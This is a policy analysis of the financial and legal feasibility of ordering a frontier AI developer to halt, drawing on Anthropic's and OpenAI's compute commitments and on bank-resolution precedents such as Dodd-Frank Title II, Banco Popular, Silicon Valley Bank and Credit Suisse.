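Shareholders cannot take back money they have already paid for new shares. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand. Refusing to fund the next round is therefore a weak threat in the short run.

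Comparing the company's cash with its spending gives a rough test of claims that a pause would bankrupt it. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, the cash would last more than five years with no revenue, leaving out salaries and other costs.

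Future bills are much larger. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in commitments to buy cloud computing, and up to $750 billion once chip leases are included. If we assume these sums fall due evenly over ten years, the cash would cover about 33 months of payments on the smaller sum or 21 months on the larger. A halt of a few weeks should therefore not make Anthropic insolvent, but a halt of two years might.

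Published totals for the commitments differ, presumably because they cover different things. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives $417 billion for future compute and infrastructure leases. An auditor should ask for the payment schedule, because the amount due in the first six months matters far more than the total.

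Much of the borrowing that funds a developer is done by other companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company owes about $35 billion, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, Broadcom would bear much of the loss, so it would have a strong reason to lobby against a long halt. The guarantee would also leave the lenders with little reason to panic. An auditor should also check whether any loan or lease treats a halt order as a default, because such a clause would turn a temporary order into an immediate demand for cash.

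**Compute suppliers.** Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's commitments, and Anthropic owes much of its total commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers owed money on those terms would still be paid during a halt, so they have no need to leave. SpaceX may be the exception. InterCapital, an investment site, describes its contract as worth $1.25 billion a month and says either side can end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX also develops its own models, so it could take the capacity back and use it to compete.

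Amazon needs its own entry, as Microsoft did in 2023, because it supplies Anthropic with computing power, owns part of the company, and has agreed to lend it money that becomes available as Amazon delivers the promised capacity.

OpenAI has the same kind of tie to Microsoft. GeekWire reports that OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, five times its 2026 revenue of about $50 billion, and that Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI.

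Customers could make a halt ruinous by leaving or spending less. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from businesses that pay by usage. Kahn reports that many of these businesses can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, roughly two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It has been trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would slow departures.

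A halt does the least harm to customers who can leave quickly. If a programmer switches to a rival's model in an afternoon, the developer loses revenue but the programmer suffers little. A hospital that has spent a year building its records system around one model will stay, and the harm a halt would do to it is the holder's best reason not to halt. The audit should record lost revenue separately from harm to users who can't switch, since lost revenue is mainly the owners' problem and harm to those users is a harm to the public.

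A government that depends on a model may resist a halt ordered by a board or a court. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize certain government contracts, though it is uncertain how far that power would reach in a dispute over a dangerous model. One department can also order a halt while another uses the product every day, so the auditor should ask each department separately rather than treat the government as one stakeholder.

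A fall in the stock market puts pressure on ministers within the hour, even though nobody chose it as a threat and there is nobody to negotiate with. The commitments above are future sales for some of the world's largest listed companies, so an order against one private developer could lower the value of millions of pensions. Officials should estimate that fall before they need to order a halt. Much of it would be a transfer or a revised guess about future profits, and only part would be a real loss to society.

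### The backstop dispute

The question of who would pay if a developer failed became public on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She spoke of a federal "backstop", a guarantee that would make the borrowing cheaper. Within hours she withdrew the word and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

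David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman also said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that other companies would carry on if it failed. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, compared with annualized revenue of about $20 billion at the time. Senator Elizabeth Warren still accused OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the rest of the economy so that the government would have to rescue it.

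Friar's remark concerned cheaper loans, not a rescue after a failure. But a guarantee would matter a great deal to a halt power. If the government guaranteed a developer's debts and then ordered it to stop, the Treasury might have to pay the lenders. The government would then be among the stakeholders with money to lose from a halt.

Warren's charge is hard to prove because developers have an ordinary reason to sign these contracts. Data centers take years to build, and suppliers want firm orders first. A holder can learn more from a contract's terms than from the motive for signing it. A contract that either side can leave after 90 days creates little financial dependence. But one that requires payment regardless of use makes the supplier depend on the developer for years, and a holder should worry about it even if the company signed in good faith.

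It was easy for Sacks to refuse, and less than three weeks later he gave an argument against his own refusal. Citing The Wall Street Journal, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. A minister about to order a halt would hear the same argument. But stopping one company would have a smaller effect, because the figure covers investment by the whole industry. Much of that money also goes on imported chips, which add nothing to domestic output when a company buys them, and data centers already under construction would still be there if one of their future tenants stopped work.

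### Are developers too large to fail?

Sacks refused a bailout on the grounds that other developers would replace one that failed. If that is right, they could also serve the customers of one that had to stop, which is a reason to think that a halt is bearable. The case that a developer can be replaced is fairly good over a period of months, because rivals sell similar models, the chips sit mostly in data centers that belong to other companies, and a supplier could rent idle capacity to someone else.

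A halted developer is much harder to replace within a few days than over a longer period. A rival needs spare chips before it can take on millions of new users, and the halted developer may still have exclusive rights to the capacity it has stopped using. Customers have to test a new model before trusting it with medical or financial work. If several developers share the same flaw, a halt might have to cover all of them, leaving no replacement.

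Developers also differ from banks in how their losses spread. Anthropic has mostly raised money from shareholders, who cannot run on it as depositors can on a bank, and who can lose their money without setting off a chain of defaults. The leases and guarantees look more like banking and deserve the closest watch. At present, $35 billion of debt, most of it backed by a large company, seems unlikely to bring down the financial system, though dozens of similar arrangements with the same few guarantors might.

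In the partial halt of June 2026, Anthropic lost the use of its two strongest models for up to 19 days, and its revenue still grew 45% in the following quarter. Mowshowitz considers that growth a slowdown, but he attributes it to weaker models, strong competition and customers' concerns about data retention. The episode is evidence against any claim that a developer of this size cannot survive losing its best models for that long. It is weak evidence about a complete shutdown, because Anthropic could keep selling its other models throughout.

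On this evidence, the leading developers are not too large to halt for a few weeks, and their owners could bear most of the financial loss. Users who cannot switch to another model in time are the harder cases. For each of them, the holder needs to know how many days switching would take and whether any other provider has the spare capacity to serve them.

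## How orderly liquidation authority keeps a failing bank running while it is taken over

Large banks also have customers who cannot switch in time. Orderly liquidation authority, which Congress created in Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, lets the government take over such a bank without cutting those customers off. The government can dismiss a failing financial company's leaders and wipe out its shareholders over a weekend while branches and payment systems keep working.

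### Bankruptcy or rescue

In September 2008 the US government could either let a large financial firm that was not an ordinary bank go bankrupt or rescue it, and it did both within two days. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. Trading partners ended their contracts with it, many clients could not get at their assets, and the panic in financial markets grew much worse. The next day the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. The loan kept AIG open, but banks that had bought protection from it against mortgage losses then received full payment, so they lost nothing by relying on a firm that had failed.

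A better procedure already existed for ordinary banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, could seize a failing bank and keep its essential services going. But it could not do this with a bank's parent company or nonbank affiliates. Title II gave it similar powers over those firms, as the FDIC's *Overview of Resolution Under Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2024) explains. Bankruptcy remains the first option for them, and Title II is a backup for when bankruptcy would seriously harm the financial system.

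### Who has to agree

The U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination* section and the provisions around it set out the decision in four steps:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC each vote on whether to recommend a takeover, and each needs two-thirds of its serving members in favor. If the company is mainly a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC. If it is mainly an insurer, the director of the Federal Insurance Office decides in the FDIC's place. The recommendation has to cover eight points, including why bankruptcy would not be appropriate and whether a private solution might save the company.
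2. The Treasury Secretary consults the president and decides whether seven conditions hold. Among them, the company must be in default or in danger of it, its failure under ordinary law must threaten financial stability, and there must be no workable private alternative.
3. The company's directors can consent, in which case the Secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver, the official who takes charge of a failed company. Shareholders and creditors cannot sue directors for consenting in good faith.
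4. If the directors refuse, the Secretary asks a federal court in Washington, DC, for permission.

The court has 24 hours to decide the case, which it hears in secret, and the company can argue against the takeover. But the U.S. Code lets the judge consider only whether the Secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in finding that the company was in or near default and that it counted as a financial company. Under that standard, a finding stands if the Secretary had a reasoned basis for it, even if the judge would have decided differently. The judge cannot reconsider whether bankruptcy would have worked.

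The process is secret and fast, which leaves creditors little time to withdraw their money. If the judge rejects the petition, the Secretary can correct it and file again at once. If the judge does not rule within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead automatically. The company can appeal within 30 days, but no court can suspend the takeover in the meantime. Anyone who recklessly reveals the proceedings faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

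The earlier steps are much easier to block. Either recommending body or the Secretary can prevent a takeover by doing nothing. The law requires the Secretary to act once all seven conditions hold, but nobody can force the Secretary to find that they do. The required reports to Congress are due only after a takeover, so officials who decide against one don't have to explain their decision in those reports.

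One of the seven conditions bears on time inconsistency. In judging whether a takeover would reduce the harm, the Secretary must consider whether it might encourage creditors and shareholders to take excessive risks. But Title II does not require the Secretary to consider the risks that refusing a takeover would encourage.

### A weekend takeover

The FDIC would prefer to take control on a Friday, just after US markets close, so that it has the weekend to prepare. It acknowledges that choosing the week is harder, because if the FDIC waits, the company may recover, but may also use up the money needed for an orderly takeover.

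As receiver, the FDIC acquires the powers of the failed company's shareholders, directors and officers. It then sets up a temporary company under its control, called a bridge company, to carry on the failed company's essential business. It moves nearly all the assets into the bridge company and leaves the shareholders' stakes and most unsecured debt in the receivership. It needs no consent from customers, other regulators or a court to do this.

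The U.S. Code's *Mandatory terms and conditions for all orderly liquidation actions* requires the FDIC to remove managers and directors responsible for the failure. The FDIC can also reclaim pay from senior executives who were substantially responsible. It keeps a list of vetted candidates to take over as directors and executives. It expects nearly everyone else to stay and has prepared ways to retain key employees. The new board runs the business from day to day, while the FDIC approves the restructuring plan, the funding plan and the most senior appointments.

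The FDIC also has to stop trading partners from leaving. Title II imposes a stay, a legal rule that prevents them for one business day from ending financial contracts, such as derivatives and short-term secured loans, on the grounds that the FDIC has taken over the firm. If the FDIC moves a contract to the bridge company within that day, the other party loses the right to cancel it because of the failure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Reform 10 Years After the Financial Crisis*, this protects a firm from runs by its derivatives counterparties better than bankruptcy would.

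It was unclear whether the stay would bind parties to contracts under foreign law, so in 2017 regulators made the largest banks write it into the contracts. Those banks have also rewritten important service contracts so that suppliers cannot end them because of a resolution.

### Only the parent company fails

A large bank is usually a group in which a parent company owns a deposit-taking bank, a securities broker and many other businesses. Separate insolvencies would break up the services these businesses share. The FDIC therefore expects to use a method called single point of entry, in which only the parent enters resolution. The bridge company replaces the parent as owner of the subsidiaries, which stay open. By 2019 the eight largest US banking groups had all adopted the same approach in their own plans for bankruptcy.

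The method works only if the parent has enough loss-absorbing capital, which is equity and debt that an authority can write down in a failure so that investors bear the losses. A Federal Reserve rule that took effect in 2017 made the parents of those eight groups issue a minimum amount of long-term debt for this purpose. The same rule bars or limits the parent's short-term borrowing, so few of its lenders can demand their money back when trouble starts. Other rules restrict how much of this debt large banks can hold in one another, since a write-down might otherwise spread losses between them.

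In an invented example, a parent company has borrowed $100 billion from bondholders and lent it to its only subsidiary, a deposit-taking bank. The bank then loses $110 billion on bad loans. The figures are for the whole group.

| Billions of dollars | Before the loss | After the loss | After the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,000 | 890 | 890 |
| Deposits and other debts of the subsidiary | 820 | 820 | 820 |
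| Long-term debt of the parent | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Equity | 80 | −30 | 70 |

The loss is $30 billion more than the group's equity, so the group is insolvent. The FDIC leaves the parent's shareholders and bondholders behind in the receivership. The bridge company, which now owns the subsidiary, cancels the $100 billion the subsidiary owed its parent. The subsidiary now has $890 billion of assets against $820 billion of debts. Its equity is 7.9% of its assets, close to the 8% it had before the loss. It can open on Monday with its deposits intact.

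The bondholders, who had lent $100 billion, receive shares in the restructured company worth $70 billion, so they lose $30 billion. The old shareholders lose all $80 billion. The FDIC expects this exchange of debt for shares to take at least nine months, because independent experts have to value the company first. The bridge company can last up to two years, and the FDIC can extend that by up to three more.

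If the bank had lost $150 billion instead, it would have been solvent after the write-down, but its equity would have been only 3.5% of its assets. Supervisors and customers might not trust a bank that weak. A loss of more than $180 billion would have reached the subsidiary's own creditors, and the FDIC might have had to put the subsidiary into a separate resolution. The parent's debt therefore has to be large enough to cover the bank's losses and also rebuild it.

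The law fixes the order in which people lose money. Shareholders lose first, followed by senior executives and directors owed salaries, lenders who agreed to rank below others, and general creditors. Contributions to employee benefit plans and the wages of ordinary staff come next, both protected up to a limit. Debts to the US government and the receiver's expenses are the last to go unpaid. The receiver should normally treat creditors of the same rank equally.

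### Where the cash comes from

The invented bank could still run out of cash. Suppose worried customers withdraw $60 billion in the first week. The bank has plenty of assets, but many are long-term loans that it cannot sell quickly at a fair price. If private lenders will not help, the FDIC can borrow from the Orderly Liquidation Fund, a credit line at the Treasury, and pass the money to the bank. This gives the bank time without changing who bears the $110 billion loss.

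The eCFR's *Maximum obligation limitation* caps how much the FDIC can borrow. For the first 30 days, the limit is normally 10% of the company's total assets in its latest accounts, which is $100 billion for the invented bank. After that, it is 90% of the assets' fair value, so the FDIC could borrow up to about $800 billion if all the assets were available for repayment. To borrow more than the first limit, or for longer than 30 days, the FDIC must agree a repayment schedule with the Treasury. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage early repayment.

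The Treasury gets its money back before staff, bondholders and nearly everyone else. If the failed company's assets do not cover the debt, the FDIC has to charge the rest of the industry, mainly financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets. This protects taxpayers from the loss, but banks that had no part in the failure might have to cover it.

### Recent changes and remaining doubts

Nobody had used these powers by April 2024, nearly 14 years after Congress created them. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, said that until the agency successfully resolved one of the largest US banks, "there will be questions as to whether it can be done" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The American Banker opinion piece *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* argued that the bank rescues of 2023 proved governments had not solved the problem.

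PolicyRisk's *Systemic Risk Determination* shows that the voting rules in Title II were still in force in September 2026, but the FDIC's practice is changing. Its chairman, Travis Hill, said in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* (May 2026) that the agency was reconsidering many aspects of how it plans for and carries out the resolution of a large bank. In an October 2025 speech, Hill had favored testing what banks can do over collecting written plans.

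In June 2026 the FDIC's Hill proposed lower insurance fees for large banks that make themselves easier to wind down (Bloomberg Government, *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees*, 2026). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, a bank would get a discount of half a basis point (0.005%) for passing a test of how quickly it can supply data, and the same again for giving the FDIC temporary access to certain systems. For a bank that pays fees on $1 trillion, each discount would be worth about $50 million a year. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, whose office supervises national banks, would go further. He argued in a statement from the OCC (2026) that the FDIC should rebuild its ability to carry out resolutions instead of spending more on planning for them.

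### What carries over to an AI developer

Title II, as written, would not cover an AI developer. A company generally has to earn at least 85% of its revenue from financial activities to qualify, and a developer that sells access to models earns almost nothing that way. Lawmakers would have to write a new statute, and they could copy some parts of Title II more safely than others.

| Part of bank resolution | Does it carry over? | Reason |
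|---|---|---|
| A finding of default | No | A bank's trouble is a shortage of money, which shows up in its accounts. An AI danger is a technical judgment that experts may dispute. |
| Secret court review within 24 hours | Mostly | Staff and suppliers would have less time to organize. But a judge would find it harder to assess a disputed model test in a day than a set of accounts. |
| Bridge company | Partly | It could run the services that are safe. It could not keep staff who wanted to leave, or recover copies that someone had already made of a model. |
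| Stay on contracts | Yes, in a wider form | Computing contracts, leases and loans matter more here than derivatives, and a halt could last for months. |
| Removal of responsible managers | Sometimes | They may understand the model best, and staff may follow them out. |
| Losses for owners and lenders | Mostly not | A halted developer may be solvent, with no shortfall for anyone to cover. |
| Emergency loans | Yes | A developer with no sales still has to pay its staff and suppliers. |
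| Open operating subsidiaries | Only the safe ones | Bank resolution aims to continue the core business, which may be exactly what a halt has to stop. |

The difference in the first row affects how much harm a mistake would do. If the FDIC wrongly takes over a bank that was close to failing, the shareholders probably had little left to lose, whereas mistakenly halting a healthy AI developer could destroy much of its value. The narrow court review in Title II is therefore easier to defend for a failing bank. A designer who wants the same speed for AI should perhaps allow only a short halt under such narrow review and require a fuller hearing to extend it.

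Shareholders of a solvent developer would also fight a takeover, because their stakes would still be valuable. They could demand compensation, because the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Wiping them out would also be self-defeating, because AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. Under Title II's order of losses, a researcher's wages would have some protection, but her shares would be last in line for payment. She would then have much the same reason to leave as OpenAI's staff had in 2023. It would be better to suspend the owners' control during a halt and let them keep their shares.

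A bank's borrowers still owe it money after the managers change, so most of its assets stay with the bank. Much of an AI developer's value lies in its researchers and in its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and the new managers might never find out. Whoever carries out a halt would therefore need to secure the weights before most employees heard about the halt. Waiting until Friday evening would help less than it does with a bank, because customers and training runs use the data centers all weekend.

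A stay copied from Title II would prevent a supplier from ending a contract because of the takeover, but not from ending it under an ordinary notice clause, such as the 90-day one that SpaceX reportedly has with Anthropic. An AI stay would have to suspend such clauses too, at least while the supplier was still being paid.

A halted AI developer would find it harder than a bridge bank to repay emergency loans. A bridge bank keeps earning money and can return to private lenders within months, but a developer under a full halt would earn nothing, so its debt would grow every month. If it could not repay, Title II's method would charge its rivals. That might be fair, since they would probably have gained its customers. But the levy would fall on a handful of companies, not a whole industry as in banking, and each of them would have a reason to oppose any long halt.

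Single point of entry may be most useful to AI as a lesson in company structure. Regulators can let a bank's parent fail because the group has put its essential services in separate companies that can keep going. An AI developer would need something close to the reverse, with the parent and the safe services continuing while the unit that trains or runs the dangerous model stops. The safe services would need their own staff, contracts and computing capacity before anyone ordered a halt. Large banks spent years simplifying their groups for resolution, under a law that lets regulators restrict their growth or make them sell businesses if they don't.

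## Whether governments have used their bank powers when it counted

Since 2008, most large economies have passed laws with the same aim as Title II, and several sizeable banks have failed under them. Officials used the new powers in Spain in June 2017 and avoided using them in Italy the same month. In March 2023, American officials used an emergency exception to protect creditors who should have lost money. A week later, the Swiss government decided against a resolution that was ready to sign.

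The US government has not yet used Title II. That is weak evidence about whether it would, because the American banks that failed in 2023 were insured banks, which the FDIC handles under its older powers. The best evidence comes from those older powers and from Title II's European counterparts.

### Spain and Italy in June 2017

Depositors were withdrawing their money from Banco Popular, Spain's sixth-largest bank, when the European Central Bank declared on 6 June 2017 that it was failing or likely to fail. Overnight the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles large failing banks in the euro area, wiped out the holdings of some 300,000 shareholders and about €2 billion of junior bonds, then sold the bank to a rival, Santander, for €1. The branches opened as usual in the morning. Depositors and senior bondholders lost nothing, and the sale used no public money. Many of the shareholders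 sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the leading cases in 2022.

This is the clearest success on record, but the agency did not follow its own plan. The plan called for a bail-in, which writes down a bank's debt or turns it into shares, after which Popular would have stayed independent. The agency decided that a bail-in would not solve the immediate problem, a shortage of cash. Santander could supply cash and was willing to buy Popular.

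Later that month, two banks in the Veneto region of Italy failed, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza. Under EU rules that had applied since 2016, investors in a bank under resolution generally have to absorb losses equal to at least 8% of its liabilities before it can receive public money. The Single Resolution Board decided that resolution was not in the public interest, because neither failure was likely to harm financial stability. The banks therefore went into liquidation under Italian law, where the 8% rule did not apply.

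Italy then argued that liquidating the two banks without help would badly damage the regional economy. The European Commission let it spend about €4.8 billion in cash and offer up to about €12 billion in guarantees so that the bank Intesa Sanpaolo would take over their healthy business. Shareholders and junior bondholders bore losses, although many small savers who had bought the junior bonds received compensation. Senior bondholders lost nothing. In July Italy also put €5.4 billion into Monte dei Paschi di Siena, under an exception for solvent banks.

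So the two Veneto banks were found too unimportant to the financial system for the tough procedure, but important enough to their region to need public money when they failed. Both findings may have been honest. But the new powers still left governments a lawful way to avoid imposing losses on voters' savings.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and more than 90% of its deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of about $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Depositors took out more than $40 billion the next day, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. They were due to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. The bank had filed its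 first resolution plan only three months earlier, and the FDIC was still reviewing it.

At first the FDIC handled Silicon Valley Bank as the law normally requires, by choosing the method that costs the insurance fund least. Insured depositors would get all their money, while uninsured depositors would get part of theirs within a week and a certificate for the rest. By Sunday officials feared that uninsured depositors would pull their money out of similar banks, and one of these, Signature Bank, had already failed. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve recommended an emergency exception, the Treasury Secretary approved it, and all depositors at both banks were protected. The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for Silicon Valley Bank, and the law required it to recover the money from other banks.

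The Financial Stability Board counts this as a resolution without a bailout. Shareholders and other unsecured creditors lost money, most senior executives lost their jobs, and taxpayers did not pay. That is accurate, but uninsured depositors had supplied most of the bank's funding, and they faced possible losses for only two days. The review also found that the bank's resemblance to other banks influenced officials more than its size did. An authority that had considered only the bank's size in advance would have misjudged its own likely response.

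The Bank of England took a harder public line with the British subsidiary. On the Friday it announced that it would put the subsidiary into insolvency unless significant new information emerged. The announcement prompted potential buyers to come forward, and by Monday the Bank of England had used its resolution powers to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The threat of insolvency helped to produce a better outcome, but it was easy to believe because the bank was small and had no critical role in the British financial system.

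### Credit Suisse

In March 2023, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, came closer to resolving one of the world's largest banks, Credit Suisse, than any other authority has. Credit Suisse had suffered years of losses and scandals, and customers had withdrawn more than CHF 100 billion (over $100 billion) the previous autumn. FINMA had given the bank full marks for resolution planning shortly before, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

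FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) reports that the regulator began drafting a resolution order for Credit Suisse in October 2022. In November, about 70 foreign officials joined an exercise in which the bank drew up the balance sheet that a resolution would require. When the run resumed in March 2023, outflows were CHF 13.2 billion on Wednesday 15 March, CHF 17.1 billion on Thursday and CHF 10.1 billion on Friday. By Sunday the order was ready to sign, foreign authorities had an English translation, and FINMA had found a new chair for the bank.

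Instead, the government arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to take over Credit Suisse, and issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal. The two options treated investors very differently.

| | Prepared resolution | Merger with UBS |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion |
| Holders of AT1 bonds (about CHF 16 billion), which are meant to absorb losses early | Lose everything | Lose everything |
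| Holders of bail-in bonds (over CHF 50 billion) | Their bonds become shares in the restructured bank | Keep their bonds |
| Central bank loans | Needed, with a state guarantee for up to CHF 100 billion | Needed, with a state guarantee for up to CHF 100 billion |
| State guarantee against losses on assets | None | Up to CHF 9 billion, after UBS has borne the first CHF 5 billion |

Both options needed public support, although the merger is often described as the one that did. Resolution would have needed it because it would have given the bank a great deal of new capital but no new cash. The main difference was that the merger spared bondholders who had bought securities designed to take losses, and paid shareholders who should have ranked behind everyone.

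The payment to shareholders grew during the negotiations. The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) found that UBS first offered CHF 1 billion. Credit Suisse refused, and officials enlarged the state's guarantees to help close the gap. In total, the state and the central bank made CHF 257 billion available, of which the central bank lent CHF 168 billion. Taxpayers faced a real risk at the time of the deal, although UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023 without having used it and the government ended up collecting fees.

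### Would the resolution have worked?

FINMA gave several reasons for preferring the merger. It considered a private solution generally better than an order from the state. Customers would trust UBS immediately, whereas they might not trust a restructured Credit Suisse. Nobody had ever carried out a bail-in of this size, and markets were already nervous after the American bank failures. Finally, if the merger did not calm the run, the bail-in bonds could still absorb losses, but after a failed restructuring only bankruptcy would be left.

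The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said of winding up a global bank, "Legally, this would be possible. In practice, however, the economic damage would be considerable" (BusinessLIVE, *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes*, 2023).

The opposing view is that the resolution would have worked and officials lacked the nerve to try it. The Financial Stability Board found that no material obstacle remained. The foreign authorities involved said they were ready to support the plan and confident in it. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times what large banks usually hold. Thirteen large investors told the reviewers that the market had expected a resolution and saw the bank's troubles as specific to Credit Suisse. A Swiss panel, the Expert Group on Banking Stability, found that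 most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed thought the risk of a global crisis was considerably smaller than the Swiss authorities did.

These witnesses had reasons to lean the way they did. The Financial Stability Board wrote the international standard for resolution, so finding it unworkable would have meant criticising its own work. The investors gave their opinions four months later, when the danger had passed and they had no decision to defend. FINMA was defending a choice it had already made. The legal position was also less settled than "ready to sign" suggests. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission saw legal difficulties with the bail-in, because American law would treat converting bonds into shares as a sale of new securities. FINMA had a way round this, but it depended on an exemption that the commission does not confirm in advance.

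The Parliamentary Investigation Committee reports that Swiss officials thought their foreign counterparts expected a serious financial meltdown if Credit Suisse went into liquidation. That fear does not count against the prepared plan, which was a restructuring that would have kept the bank open.

It is fairly clear that the Swiss could have carried out the resolution, but much less clear that customers would then have stopped withdrawing money. Having 44% capital might not have been enough, because Credit Suisse met its capital requirements throughout the run. Depositors were leaving because they doubted the bank had a future, and a bail-in addresses that doubt only indirectly. The Spanish case six years earlier had shown the same mismatch between the remedy and the problem.

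FINMA regards resolution as a last resort, to be used only when nothing better is available, and the state could keep improving the alternative by adding guarantees. Even brave officials following that rule would probably have made the same choice, so it is also not quite right to blame a lack of nerve. They would make the same choice again whenever a buyer was available.

FINMA says it would have ordered the restructuring if the banks had not reached a deal that Sunday, but the committee could not establish this. After 79 hearings, it concluded that the authorities apparently had no agreed plan B and might have chosen restructuring, temporary public ownership, a forced sale or bankruptcy. They may have lacked an agreed plan partly because the full government heard the estimated costs of each option only on the Saturday, and only orally, although officials had worked on those estimates for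 weeks.

Fear of the reaction had also slowed the preparations. In November 2022 officials considered emergency legislation for the state-guaranteed loans that any solution was likely to need. They held back, partly because Credit Suisse worried about how the public would react. The bank also declined emergency loans from the central bank three times that autumn, partly because borrowing would have been a sign of weakness.

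### Courts and reforms since the merger

The improvised route also carried legal risks. In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court cancelled FINMA's order to write off the AT1 bonds. It held that the order lacked an adequate legal basis, partly because Credit Suisse had still met its capital requirements. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt*, were unsure whether the ruling would leave UBS owing billions. The case was still before the Federal Supreme Court a year later, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

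The Swiss government has done better in other cases. In July 2026 a New York appeals court refused to revive bondholders' suit against Switzerland (Frank, 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). The Swiss Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers and limited the state's liability (Feller and Frey, 2026, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*). In October the same court found that the finance ministry had acted lawfully when it cut bonuses for the top three levels of Credit Suisse's management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026).

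Together, these rulings make it less risky for a future Swiss government to improvise. That is reassuring in an emergency, but it makes the government less likely to use the prepared alternative.

Reform has been slow by comparison. In 2016, international guidance recommended a public loan facility for banks in resolution, but the Swiss bill to create a permanent one was still in parliament in December 2024. In June 2025 the government proposed requiring UBS to fully back its foreign subsidiaries with capital, which the government estimated would require about $26 billion more. It also proposed clearer personal responsibility for senior bankers and stronger powers for FINMA. UBS has opposed the capital increase, and some politicians have warned that it might move abroad, as SwissCommunity's *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* describes. The rescue made UBS larger,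 and the bank can now use the threat of leaving to resist rules meant to make another rescue unnecessary.

### What bond prices reveal about rescues

A handful of failures is a small sample, so economists also look at prices. If investors expect a government to rescue a bank's creditors, they will lend to it more cheaply than its risk would justify. The extra interest that a borrower pays above a safe rate is called the spread. Credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure a lender against default, have a similar price. As a rough approximation:

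spread = d × L × (1 − p)

Here d is the yearly chance that the bank becomes insolvent, L is the share of their money that creditors would lose without a rescue, and p is the chance of a rescue. Suppose d is 1% and L is 60%. If there were no chance of a rescue, the spread would be 0.60%. If the actual spread is 0.18%, investors are behaving as if the chance of a rescue were 70%. If the spread later doubles to 0.36% while d and L stay the same, the implied chance has fallen to 40%.

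Estimating d is the hard part. Researchers usually infer it from the bank's debts and the level and volatility of its share price, reasoning that shareholders lose money first when a bank nears insolvency.

In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu estimate how creditors' expectations of a rescue changed after Lehman's failure. They fit a model of how a bank becomes insolvent to credit-swap prices, share prices and accounts for the largest American banks, then compare what creditors charged for the same insolvency risk before and after the failure. On this measure, the cost of large banks' wholesale borrowing more than doubled. In their model, a large fall in the expected chance of a rescue explains the rise.

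This is better evidence that the odds fell than of where they now stand. In the invented example, a doubled spread fits a drop from 70% to 40% and a drop from 60% to 20% equally well. To choose between them, a researcher has to assume the odds in one of the two periods.

Other things could produce the same pattern:

- Investors may have learned in 2008 that banks were riskier than they had thought. If d had really doubled to 2% and the researcher missed it, the spread would have doubled with no change in the chance of a rescue.
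- The loss-absorbing debt that large banks' parent companies now issue raises L. A bond can become riskier in this way even if the government is just as willing to save the bank.
- Lenders may demand more compensation for any given risk after a crisis, or for holding a contract that has become harder to sell.
- An expected rescue lowers a bank's borrowing costs and so supports its share price, which can make the bank look safer than it is.

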